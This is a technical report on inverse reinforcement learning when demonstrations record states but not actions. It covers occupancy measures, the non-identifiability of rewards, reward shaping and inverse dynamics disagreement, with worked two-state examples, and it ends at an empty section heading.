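# Inverse reinforcement learning from recorded states without actions

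## States, actions, occupancy measures and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone writes down a reward function, which gives a number for each situation and choice, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, a competent agent, called the expert, has already done the task, and the aim is to find a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

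Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost behind it. Economists took up a similar question in the 1970s, hoping to infer utility functions from observed choices. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gives two uses for the inferred reward, which are helping an apprentice acquire a skill and helping a scientist find out what a natural system is optimising. Knowing the reward can also help predict how the expert will act after the environment changes, when patterns in past behaviour may no longer hold.

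The textbook version of inverse reinforcement learning assumes a record that alternates states and actions, but many records contain only states. A video of someone pouring tea shows the positions of the hand and the pot, but not the forces in the muscles. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, point to internet videos as a large source of skills that methods requiring actions cannot use, and to motion clips that come without action labels. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, give the example of a robot arm, where the joint angles are the state and the joint torques are the action. Collecting both can be hard or impossible, for instance where there is little access to physical demonstrators.

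Position traces are another common case, and how much information about actions they lose depends on how finely the model defines an action. In the route-choice models that Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, the state is a junction or a stretch of road and the action is the choice of where to go next, so two successive positions reveal the action. If the actions are throttle and steering instead, the same trace no longer determines what the driver did. The ambiguity is greater still for a robot hand with redundant joints because, as Yang and colleagues note, countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose.

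### The decision process

The standard setting is a Markov decision process with finite sets of states s and actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) (the dynamics of the environment), a starting distribution ν₀(s), a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and an agent with reward r wants the policy with the highest expected value of Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ). A reward t steps away therefore counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. In IRL the observer typically knows the dynamics, or can sample from them, but does not know r.

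The rest of this report uses a small example with two states, 0 and 1. The agent starts in either state with probability 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. It has two actions, "go 0" and "go 1". Whichever state the agent is in, each action leads to the state it names with probability 0.8 and to the other state with probability 0.2.

### Three occupancies

A policy produces an endless stream of states and actions. An occupancy measure compresses the stream into a finite table. The state-action occupancy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a:

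μ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor (1−γ) makes the entries sum to one. If the process stops after each step with probability 1−γ, then μ(s,a) is the probability that (s,a) is the last state and action before it stops. Some papers, including the one by Yang and colleagues, omit the factor, so their occupancies are larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is two in the example.

Two coarser tables matter when the record lacks actions. The state occupancy is the discounted share of time in each state, and the state-transition occupancy is the discounted share of steps that go from s to s′, whatever the action:

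d(s) = Σₐ μ(s,a)

ρ(s,s′) = Σₐ μ(s,a) P(s′|s,a)

Both d and ρ are linear functions of μ. Each of their entries is a weighted sum of entries of μ, and the weights (ones for d, transition probabilities for ρ) do not depend on the policy. In the example, ρ(0,1) = 0.8 μ(0,go 1) + 0.2 μ(0,go 0). Summing ρ(s,s′) over s′ gives d(s). So μ determines ρ, and ρ determines d, but recovering ρ from d or μ from ρ generally requires extra information.

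With unlimited data, an observer could recover d from unordered snapshots, suitably weighted for discounting. If the snapshots were in order, the observer could also recover ρ. Neither kind of data contains μ directly.

### The occupancy polytope

Plenty of non-negative tables that sum to one are not the occupancy of any policy. Time spent in a state has to be accounted for: the agent either started there or arrived from somewhere. That gives one equation per state,

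Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1−γ) ν₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) μ(s′,a′),

together with μ(s,a) ≥ 0. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, use the usual name for these, the Bellman flow constraints, and the comparison with traffic is apt, since what flows into a junction must also flow out. The tables that satisfy the constraints form a polytope, a flat-sided convex body, and this is the occupancy polytope.

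Syed and colleagues prove that the polytope contains the occupancies of policies and nothing else. Given a μ that satisfies the constraints, the policy that produces it is

π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / d(s).

This holds because substituting this policy into the flow constraints turns them into equations in d alone, in which d(s) equals (1−γ)ν₀(s) plus γ times the flow into s when the agent follows π. Because γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. The true state occupancy of π satisfies them, so it must be d. In a known environment, the state-action occupancy μ and the policy therefore carry the same information, except that μ does not determine the policy at states the agent never visits.

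In the example, let q be the total share of time the agent spends pressing "go 1", in either state, so q = μ(0,go 1) + μ(1,go 1). The flow constraint for state 1 reads

d(1) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × [0.8q + 0.2(1−q)] = 0.35 + 0.3q.

Since q lies between 0 and 1, every policy spends between 35% and 65% of its discounted time in state 1. The table μ has four entries and must satisfy two flow equations, so the possible tables form a two-dimensional polytope, here a quadrilateral. Its four corners correspond to the four deterministic policies.

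| Policy | μ(0,go 1) | μ(0,go 0) | μ(1,go 1) | μ(1,go 0) | q | d(1) | ρ(0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "go 1" | 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Always "go 0" | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Try to stay put | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Try to switch | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The agent that tries to stay put and the agent that tries to switch states take opposite actions in every state. They have the same state occupancy but different state-transition occupancies.

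### The linear program and its dual

A policy's expected discounted reward, multiplied by (1−γ), is just Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a). Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program: maximise Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a) over the occupancy polytope. Like every linear program it has a dual, which here has one variable V(s) for each state:

minimise (1−γ) Σₛ ν₀(s)V(s)

subject to V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a] ≥ r(s,a) for every s and a.

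The constraint makes V(s) at least as large as the reward of any action plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. Push V down as far as that allows and the result is the optimal value function, the most an agent can expect to collect from each state onward. (Some authors call the program in V the primal and the program in μ the dual. The mathematics is the same.)

One identity ties the two programs together, and it does most of the work in the rest of the subject. Multiply the flow constraint for each state by V(s) and add up over states. After rearranging,

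Σ μ(s,a) (V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a]) = (1−γ) Σₛ ν₀(s)V(s).

This holds for every μ in the polytope and for any function V at all. Subtract Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a) from both sides:

(1−γ) Σₛ ν₀(s)V(s) − Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a) = Σ μ(s,a) [V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a] − r(s,a)].

If V satisfies the dual constraints, every square bracket on the right is zero or positive, so the dual objective is never below the reward of any policy. The two are equal exactly when the bracket is zero for every action the policy takes, and the theory of linear programming guarantees that some V and μ achieve this.

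Suppose the expert in the example gets reward 1 in state 1 and reward 0 in state 0. Its objective is then d(1) = 0.35 + 0.3q, so it should always press "go 1", which gives 0.65. In the dual, V(0) = 0.8 and V(1) = 1.8, and the objective is also 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.8) = 0.65. The bracket is 0 for "go 1" and 0.3 for "go 0" in both states. Each unit of discounted time spent pressing "go 0" therefore lowers the objective by 0.3, which is why q has coefficient 0.3 in the formula for d(1).

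### The inverse question and two kinds of expert

IRL fixes the occupancy and solves for the reward. Write μE for the expert's state-action occupancy. For which r does μE maximise Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a)? The identity answers this at once: r qualifies if some V exists for which the square bracket is non-negative everywhere and zero wherever μE(s,a) > 0. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give the same set a geometric description. It is the normal cone of the polytope at μE, meaning all the directions r in which no point of the polytope lies further out than μE does. (They also rescale the rewards, to fix their overall size.)

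The set of rewards that explain an expert's behavior always contains more than the true reward. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it explains any expert's behavior. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* names this degeneracy as a key issue and suggests a heuristic remedy, which is to choose a reward that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This heuristic selects a reward but adds no evidence that that reward is the true one.

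How much a record can narrow the set depends on what one assumes about the expert. An exactly optimal expert takes only actions that maximise expected reward, and typically that means a single action in each state. Suppose that such an expert always presses "go 1". Solving the conditions above for the example leaves two inequalities, one for s = 0 and one for s = 1:

r(s,go 1) − r(s,go 0) + 0.3 [r(1,go 1) − r(0,go 1)] ≥ 0.

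Any reward that passes both will do. The expert's behaviour says which button is better and nothing about how much better.

A soft-optimal expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. At every step it receives r(s,a) plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, where entropy measures how evenly it spreads its choices and λ > 0 sets the weight. Cao and colleagues derive the resulting policy:

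π(a|s) = exp{[Q(s,a) − V(s)]/λ}, with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)|s,a].

Here V is the value function with the entropy bonus included. Every action has nonzero probability, and better actions have higher probability. As λ goes to zero, the policy approaches an exactly optimal one. With reward 1 in state 1, Q is 0.3 higher for "go 1" than for "go 0", so a soft-optimal expert presses "go 1" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.3/λ)), which is about 0.57 for λ = 1 and 0.95 for λ = 0.1.

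The hesitation is informative. An observer who sees the policy with λ = 1 can replace "≥ 0" in the two inequalities by "= 0.3", which leaves two equations in four unknown rewards. Cao and colleagues prove the general version. For a soft-optimal policy with known λ, choose any function V you like, and exactly one reward fits:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a].

The remaining freedom is one number per state. This is a large gain over the inequalities, but it comes entirely from the modelling assumption. The observer must believe that the expert's lapses follow this formula and must know λ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present entropy regularisation as a model of bounded rationality, which is reasonable for some experts but plainly wrong for one that never takes one of the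 available actions.

### Potential shaping

The free function V in that formula is an instance of something older. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step without changing which policy is optimal. Along any path the added terms telescope: the γΦ(s′) from one step cancels against the −Φ(s) of the next once discounting is applied, and only −Φ(s₀) survives. The agent has no control over where it starts. The identity from the linear program gives the same result for occupancies. With Φ in place of V, shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, −(1−γ)Σν₀(s)Φ(s). So the whole ranking of policies stays as it was, well beyond the policy at the top. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put it geometrically: the shaping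 terms form a subspace perpendicular to the occupancy polytope.

Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that without further assumptions about the decision process, any transformation other than shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number may yield suboptimal policies. Cao and colleagues point out that, for one fixed set of dynamics, shaping does not generate all the rewards that fit a given exactly optimal policy. In the example, adding 1 to the reward for "go 1" in both states keeps "always go 1" optimal, and no choice of Φ produces that change. For a soft-optimal expert, this addition would shift the action probabilities, and shaping is the only ambiguity that remains when the observer knows the policy.

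Shaping can turn a reward that depends only on the state into one that depends only on the action. For example, we can shape the reward of 1 for being in state 1 with the potential Φ(0) = 0, Φ(1) = 1. In state 0, "go 1" then earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and "go 0" earns 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In state 1, the term −Φ(1) cancels the original reward of 1, so the two actions again earn 0.4 and 0.1.

No amount of behaviour can distinguish the two rewards as long as the buttons keep working as they do. If the buttons are switched so that "go 1" mostly leads to state 0, the two rewards lead to different behaviour. An agent with the button reward still presses "go 1" and now spends only 35% of its discounted time in the state the original expert wanted.

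### State-only records and state-only rewards

"State-only" has two unrelated meanings in the literature. A state-only record is demonstration data in which the camera or logging software did not capture actions, and Burnwal and colleagues use the word in this sense in "state-only imitation learning". Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use "state-only reward" to mean a reward r(s) that depends only on the current state, which is a claim about what the expert cares about.

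The algorithm AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) shows how easily the two get mixed up. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to learn a reward g(s) that depends on the state alone, in the hope that such a reward would survive a change of dynamics. It sounds like a natural tool for data without actions, and it cannot use them. AIRL trains a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's steps from those of the current policy π, of the form

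D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / [exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)], with f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h acts as a shaping potential, so g does not have to include the shaping term. In this version f ignores the action, but the denominator still contains π(a|s), the probability that the current policy would take action a in state s. Evaluating the denominator on an expert's step therefore requires knowing which action the expert took.

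GAIfO, an imitation method that Yang and colleagues analyse, trains its discriminator on state pairs (s,s′), so it needs no expert actions. Its training signal depends on the transition, not just the current state.

Missing action data does not justify assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Yang and colleagues observe that in many tasks, including robotic manipulation and locomotion, the reward depends on the action as well as the state. A torque uses the same energy whether or not anyone recorded it. In the two-state example, writing the reward as r(s) assumes that the expert wanted to be in state 1, but the expert may instead have liked pressing "go 1". An observer cannot tell which is true from the recorded states or, with the wiring fixed, even from the states and button presses together.

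## What recorded states reveal about the missing actions

A reward explains a record of states only if it makes optimal at least one policy that would have produced those states. An observer without actions can therefore start by finding all such policies, called the compatible policies. We assume for now that the observer knows the dynamics and has enough data to know the occupancies exactly. The compatible policies can then be found by solving linear equations, and the answer depends heavily on whether the record keeps the states in order.

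### Policies that fit the state occupancy

Take a record of unordered states, so that the observer knows d and nothing else. A state-action occupancy μ fits the record if its entries are non-negative and, for every state s,

Σₐ μ(s,a) = d(s)

γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) μ(s′,a′) = d(s) − (1−γ)ν₀(s).

The first equation requires μ(s,a), summed over actions, to equal d(s), the recorded time spent in each state. The second is the Bellman flow constraint with the recorded d substituted in. Dividing any solution μ(s,a) by d(s) gives a policy compatible with the recorded states.

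To see how many solutions there are, take two of them and subtract. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. The difference δ(s,a) has to sum to zero over the actions in each state, which leaves |S|(|A|−1) free numbers. It also has to leave the flow into each state unchanged, which adds |S| equations, but some of these may be redundant. To find out how many, multiply the flow equation for each state by some number Φ(s) and add them all up:

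Σ δ(s,a) E[Φ(s′)|s,a] = 0.

If the expected value of Φ at the next step is the same for every action available in a state, this sum is zero automatically, because δ already sums to zero over actions. That combination of equations then restricts nothing. A function Φ with this property is an action-independent potential, and if such functions form a space of dimension k, only |S|−k of the flow equations do any work. The compatible occupancies therefore have

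|S|(|A|−1) − (|S|−k)

degrees of freedom. Constant functions always qualify, so k is at least 1. It is larger when part of the state is beyond the agent's influence. If the state includes the weather, for instance, any function of the weather alone has the same expected value whatever the agent does.

The count assumes that the expert visits every state and that d lies in the interior of the set of state occupancies that policies can produce. If d is on the boundary of that set, requiring μ to have no negative entries can remove some or all of the freedom.

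In the two-state example, the formula gives 2 × 1 − (2 − 1) = 1. A record with d(1) = 0.5 fits any policy that presses "go 1" with probability p in state 0 and 1 − p in state 1. Setting p = 0 gives the agent that always tries to stay put, and p = 1 gives the agent that always tries to switch. If d(1) = 0.6, the probability of "go 1" in state 0 must be between 0.58 and 1. At the maximum, d(1) = 0.65, the only compatible policy is "always go 1".

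An exactly optimal expert that cares only about being in state 1 ends up at that edge, and an observer can work out all its actions from unordered snapshots. A soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability, so its d stays in the interior and the full degree of freedom remains. This randomness helps an observer who can see the actions, but it makes the actions harder to reconstruct from states alone.

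### What the order of the states adds

If the record keeps the states in order, the observer also knows ρ. Dividing ρ(s,s′) by d(s) gives the frequency with which state s led to state s′, and this frequency is a mixture:

ρ(s,s′)/d(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a).

The distribution of next states from a given state is a mixture of each action's next-state distribution, weighted by how often the expert chose that action there. The observer can solve for these weights one state at a time. The flow constraints add no further information, since they depend on μ only through ρ.

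Suppose two policies produce the same next-state frequencies from state s. Let c(a) be the difference between their probabilities of taking action a in s. Then Σₐ c(a)P(s′|s,a) = 0 for every next state s′. If the actions' next-state distributions are linearly independent, every c(a) is zero, so the two policies agree in that state.

If the distributions are linearly dependent, some non-zero c satisfies the equation. Summing it over s′ gives Σₐ c(a) = 0, because each distribution sums to one. Adding a small multiple of c to any policy that uses all the actions then gives a different policy with identical transitions. So ρ determines the policy, whatever the policy is, exactly when the next-state distributions of the actions are linearly independent in every visited state. When they are not, and the policy uses all the actions, the number of degrees of freedom in a state is the number of actions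 minus the number of independent distributions. This condition for determining the policy always fails in a task with more actions than possible next states.

The original two buttons pass it. In state 0, the frequency of moving to state 1 is 0.2 + 0.6π(go 1|0), so

π(go 1|0) = [ρ(0,1)/d(0) − 0.2] / 0.6.

The formula gives 0 for the agent that tries to stay put, which has ρ(0,1) = 0.10, and 1 for the agent that tries to switch, which has ρ(0,1) = 0.40. The divisor 0.6 is the difference between the two buttons' probabilities of switching the state. If each button worked only 55% of the time, the divisor would be 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the measured frequency would become an error of ten points in the estimated policy. Passing the test therefore does little to ensure an accurate estimate when the actions have nearly the same effects.

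Adding a third button, "toss", which leads to state 1 with probability 0.5 from either state, can make the expert's actions ambiguous. Its next-state distribution is the average of the other two, so pressing it has the same effect on the states as choosing between "go 0" and "go 1" with a fair coin flip. If state 0 leads to state 1 half the time, the expert might always press "toss" there, never press it and choose evenly between the other buttons, or mix the two strategies. Two degrees of freedom remain, one for each state, compared with three if only d were known. Particular records can still be unambiguous. If state 0 leads to state 1 80% of the time, the expert must always be pressing "go 1" there, because any other choice would lower that percentage.

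Longer stretches of the trajectory do not help either. If the expert's policy depends only on the current state, the starting distribution and the transition frequencies ρ(s,s′)/d(s) determine the probability of every sequence of states, so two policies that share both cannot be distinguished from recorded states.

### Inverse dynamics disagreement

The inverse dynamics is the probability that the agent took action a, given that the state went from s to s′. By Bayes' rule,

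I(a|s,s′) = π(a|s)P(s′|s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s)P(s′|s,b).

Yang and colleagues used it to measure how far an imitator can be from the expert after matching the expert's transitions. Their distance measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Let μ, ρ and I belong to the imitator and μE, ρE and IE to the expert, with both acting under the same dynamics.

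The discounted share of steps that start in s, use action a and end in s′ factorises in two ways:

μ(s,a)P(s′|s,a) = ρ(s,s′)I(a|s,s′).

Compare the imitator's version of this quantity with the expert's. On the left-hand side, the dynamics P appear in both and cancel inside the logarithm, which leaves D(μ‖μE). On the right-hand side, the logarithm splits into a sum. Equating the two gives the theorem:

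D(μ‖μE) = D(ρ‖ρE) + Σ ρ(s,s′) D(I(·|s,s′)‖IE(·|s,s′)).

The last term, the inverse dynamics disagreement, can't be negative, so an imitator that matches the expert's state-action occupancy also matches the transitions. It may still choose different actions if it matches only the transitions.

The three-button example shows how large the term can be. Suppose the expert presses "toss" 80% of the time and each of the other buttons 10% of the time, in both states. An imitator presses "toss" 20% of the time and each of the others 40%. Both move to state 1 half the time, so D(ρ‖ρE) = 0. The divergence between their state-action occupancies is 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.83, and all of it is inverse dynamics disagreement.

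Yang and colleagues add the corollary that if the dynamics are injective in the action, the disagreement vanishes and matching transitions is equivalent to matching actions. In the main text, they use "injective" to mean that each transition has a unique action. In the appendix, they prove the corollary by assuming that each action leads with certainty to a single next state and that no other action leads there. The corollary is right under that assumption, since the transition reveals the action whatever the policy. It also holds when an action has several possible outcomes, as long as no other action available in the same state can produce any of them.

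In its ordinary mathematical sense, though, "injective" only means that different actions have different next-state distributions, which is too weak to ensure that transitions determine state-action occupancies. If the two "go" buttons are perfectly reliable, the distributions over states 0 and 1 are (1,0) for "go 0", (0,1) for "go 1" and (½,½) for "toss", which are all different. The expert and imitator from the last example still produce identical transitions, but their state-action occupancies differ by 0.83, as before.

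Linear independence lies between the two conditions. The original buttons, which work 80% of the time, are linearly independent, so an imitator that matches the transitions exactly also matches the actions. But either button can cause either transition, so the inverse dynamics depend on the policy. If an agent presses both buttons equally often in state 0, a move to state 1 came from "go 1" with probability 0.8. If it presses "go 1" 90% of the time, the probability is 0.97. The two divergences in the corollary therefore differ until the imitator reaches the expert's policy, when both reach zero.

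### The 2019 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the theorem in a gridworld, a small maze in which the agent moves one cell at a time. Reaching the target earned 100 points, and each ordinary move deducted 1. They added copies of each move that had the same effect on position but deducted 5 points. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning and compared three imitation methods. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) used the expert's actions, GAIfO matched only state transitions, and their own method, IDDM, matched transitions while encouraging varied behaviour.

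| Versions of each move | GAIL | GAIfO | IDDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 55.7 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 48.3 | 56.0 |
| 11 | 69 | 28.3 | 49.0 |

With one version of each move, all three scored about the same, as the corollary predicts. GAIfO fell further behind GAIL as the number of versions grew, and the gap reached about 41 points with eleven versions.

By a rough calculation, picking at random among the versions of each move would account for most of GAIfO's decline. The scores in the first row suggest a route of about 14 moves. An agent that followed this route and picked versions at random would lose an average of 3, 4 and 4.6 points per move in the other three rows and score about 58, 44 and 35, which is close to GAIfO's scores. IDDM's scores are higher, which is puzzling because nothing in its data or objective distinguishes a move that loses few points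 from a copy that loses more. Its advantage in the maze therefore can't come from identifying the expert's version, and chance variation between runs may be part of the explanation.

IDDM encourages variety because of a second theorem. Once the transitions match, the inverse dynamics disagreement is at most a constant minus the entropy of the imitator's state-action occupancy. The method therefore maximises that entropy, which lowers the upper bound but not necessarily the disagreement itself. For the expert that presses "toss" 80% of the time, an imitator that presses all three buttons equally has the highest possible entropy and a disagreement of 0.51, while one that always presses "toss" has no entropy in its choices and a disagreement of only 0.22. Maximising entropy hedges between actions that look the same in the recorded states, and it works well only if the expert also spread its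 choices among them.

The way IDDM estimates the entropy of the states has a smaller problem. The estimator assumes that the next state and the action together determine the previous state. The paper derives this from the dynamics being deterministic, but deterministic dynamics can take two different states to the same next state under the same action. In a typical gridworld, an agent that steps left into a wall stays where it is, and an agent that steps left from one cell to the right ends up in the same cell.

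Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on six simulated control tasks, using five random seeds for each method. The table gives average returns on the three hardest tasks, in which the agent controls a hopping leg, a running two-legged figure and a four-legged walker. GAIfO-s is a version of GAIfO that uses single states instead of pairs, and BCO (behavioural cloning from observation) estimates the missing actions before imitating.

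| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,646 | 5,989 | 5,747 |
| GAIL (sees actions) | 3,250 | 6,279 | 5,509 |
| IDDM | 3,301 | 5,699 | 2,800 |
| BCO | 1,266 | 4,557 | 563 |
| GAIfO | 1,021 | 3,955 | −1,415 |
| GAIfO-s | 1,023 | 2,897 | −5,062 |

GAIfO did better than GAIfO-s on two of these tasks and about equally well on Hopper, which fits the idea that transitions carry information that single states lack. IDDM did much better than GAIfO on all three.

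It is less clear that inverse dynamics disagreement explains that advantage. The simulators are deterministic, and the four-legged walker has 8 motor commands and 111 state variables, so different motor commands in the same state should usually produce different next states. If they do, each transition has a unique action, and the corollary implies that GAIL and GAIfO have equivalent objectives. The gap of almost 7,000 points between them on this task would then come from the difficulty of optimising the objective with limited data. The extra entropy may have helped IDDM simply by making it explore more. The gridworld is a better test of the theorem because the states there can't be used to tell the copies apart.

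### Filling in the actions

An observer that can act in the environment can use its own experience to infer the expert's missing actions. Torabi, Warnell and Stone proposed this in 2018 as behavioural cloning from observation. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the agent first acts in the environment and records its own states and actions. It uses this data to train an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action from each pair of successive states. It then labels the expert's state pairs with the model's predictions and trains a policy on them by supervised learning. As the policy improves, the agent collects new data and updates the model.

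The formula for I(a|s,s′) contains the policy π, so a model trained on the agent's own data learns the agent's inverse dynamics. These differ from the expert's wherever more than one action can cause the same transition. Yang and colleagues point out that the method is therefore circular, because the agent would already need the right policy to get the right inverse dynamics model. They conclude that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

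The two-button example shows the size of the error. Suppose the expert always presses "go 1" and the agent starts by pressing both buttons equally often. In state 0, 80% of the expert's steps lead to state 1, and the model assigns "go 1" a probability of 0.8 for these steps. The remaining 20% lead back to state 0 because the button misfired, and for these the model assigns "go 1" a probability of only 0.2. If labels are drawn with these probabilities, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them are "go 1", when the correct figure is 100%.

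If the agent adopts the 68% policy, collects fresh data and refits the model, the next round of labels raises the figure to 79%, and two more rounds raise it to 84% and then 88%. With exact models and labels drawn in proportion to their probabilities, this loop is the expectation-maximisation algorithm for estimating the weights of a mixture. In this problem, every local maximum of the likelihood of the expert's transitions is a global maximum, so the loop converges to a compatible policy as long as the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability. If the actions are linearly independent, the expert's policy is the only compatible one. A neural network trained on limited data need not behave like this idealised version.

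When actions are linearly dependent, the loop still converges, but the result depends on the agent's initial policy. Suppose "toss" is available, the expert moves to state 1 half the time, and the agent starts by pressing all three buttons equally often. Each button then receives one third of the labels, so the policy doesn't change and the procedure stops, even though the expert may have pressed only one of the buttons. The labelled dataset looks like a complete record of states and actions, and nothing in it shows that the agent's initial policy determined how the actions were divided.

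Yang and colleagues also report that BCO's performance on Hopper and Ant dropped as training went on, and they suspect that the inverse dynamics model overfitted. The final step trains the policy by supervised learning, and Burnwal and colleagues note that one wrong prediction can cause such a policy to drift into states that the demonstrations never covered, where it has no examples to follow.

### Unobserved choices in econometrics

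Economists have studied the same problem for agents whose actions are private. For example, voters can see how much a state government spends, but not how hard the governor works. This research uses dynamic discrete choice, a field that infers people's preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the field as addressing the same problem as IRL with largely the same mathematics. In dynamic discrete choice models, a person's choices look random because the person sees things that the researcher does not. Under the standard assumption about these hidden influences, the choice probabilities have the same form as those of a soft-optimal expert.

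Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, study what a researcher can infer from states alone when the actions' effects are also unknown. This is harder than the earlier problem because the observed next-state distribution is still a mixture, but the researcher knows neither the weights nor the distributions being mixed. If state 0 leads to state 1 half the time and nobody knows what the buttons do, almost any pair of button effects could produce that result.

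Their main result avoids this problem by comparing different times. It applies to a task with a fixed end, a continuous state and two possible actions, such as working hard or shirking. A person close to the end of a job has less reason to work hard, so the choice probabilities change over time. They assume that the effects of working hard stay the same, so any change in how one state leads to the next must come from a change in the choices.

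The assumptions are specific. The process is Markov, and the hidden influences on choice affect the next state only through the choice itself. The next state equals m(y,s) + η, where y is the action, m is an unknown function and η is noise with mean zero. The noise has the same distribution in every period and, given the current state, does not depend on the action. Fix a current state, and write m₁ and m₀ for the average next state after hard work and after shirking. If p is the probability of hard work in a given period, the average next state in that period is

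p m₁ + (1−p) m₀.

Two periods give two such equations, with four unknowns: m₁, m₀ and a value of p for each period. Subtracting one period's variance of the next state from the other's gives a third equation, because the unknown variance of the noise is the same in both periods and cancels. The third moments, which measure skewness, give a fourth equation in the same way.

For example, let m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, and let p be 0.8 in an early period and 0.4 in a late one. The averages are 0.8 and 0.4. The choice adds p(1−p) to the variance, which is 0.16 early and 0.24 late, so the variance differs by −0.08 between the two periods. Hu and Xin's equations then give

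m₀ + m₁ = [−0.08 + (0.8² − 0.4²)] / (0.8 − 0.4) = 1.

The third moments give m₀m₁ = 0, so the two values are 0 and 1, and the averages return the original probabilities. The arithmetic doesn't show which value belongs to hard work, so Hu and Xin must also assume that hard work shifts the distribution of outcomes upwards. The method also fails if the averages in the two periods are equal, but a researcher can check this in the data.

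In the IRL setting from the earlier sections, which has no fixed end, the expert's policy does not change over time. Hu and Xin substitute a variable z that affects what the expert wants but not how the state changes. Comparing values of z then serves the same purpose as comparing periods.

Discrete states, like those in the two-state example, are more difficult. Hu and Xin state that a single discrete state variable does not identify the choice probabilities and transition rules, though requiring the choices to solve the person's optimisation problem can narrow them down locally. With two discrete state variables, identification is possible if, given the action, the two evolve independently and each depends only on its own previous value. The two variables then act as separate measurements of the same hidden action. A further condition is that certain matrices are invertible, including the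 matrix whose columns are the next-state distributions of the actions. For a square matrix, this is the same as the linear-independence test, which therefore still applies when the dynamics are unknown but is no longer enough.

In simulations with 10,000 people and ten periods, Hu and Xin's estimates were close to the true values but consistently too high. Across four versions of the dynamics, they estimated the value of the state at 0.84 to 0.88 (true value 0.8) and the cost of effort at 0.33 to 0.35 (true value 0.3).

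They also applied the method to 142 US governors who served between 1950 and 2000 and could not run again. The state variable was the logarithm of public spending per person, and the hidden action was effort. They estimate that the probability of shirking was 31 percent higher in the last year of a term than in the first, but there is no record of effort to check this against. The method assumes that the effects of each action never change, so if something else, such as the budget calendar, alters spending late in a term, the method will treat that as a change in effort. In a revised version of *Identification and estimation of dynamic structural models with unobserved choices*, Hu and Xin (2020) extend the analysis to data in which choices are partly missing.

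Machine learning researchers have recently encountered the same identification problem with video. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, studies latent action policy learning, which learns action categories from unlabelled video, and offers an explanation of why discrete categories work well in practice. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) considers records that also show which demonstrator produced each transition. If the demonstrators face the same dynamics but make different choices, the demonstrator's identity can play the same role as Hu and Xin's z. Even when this works, swapping the names of two recovered actions changes nothing in the video, so matching them to a robot's motor commands requires either some labelled steps or an ordering assumption like the one about hard work.

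## How many more rewards fit when actions are missing

Each compatible policy is optimal under its own set of rewards. A reward r(s,a) is consistent with a record of states if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and the consistent reward set is their union. For now, r can be any function of the state and the action.

### The rewards that fit one policy

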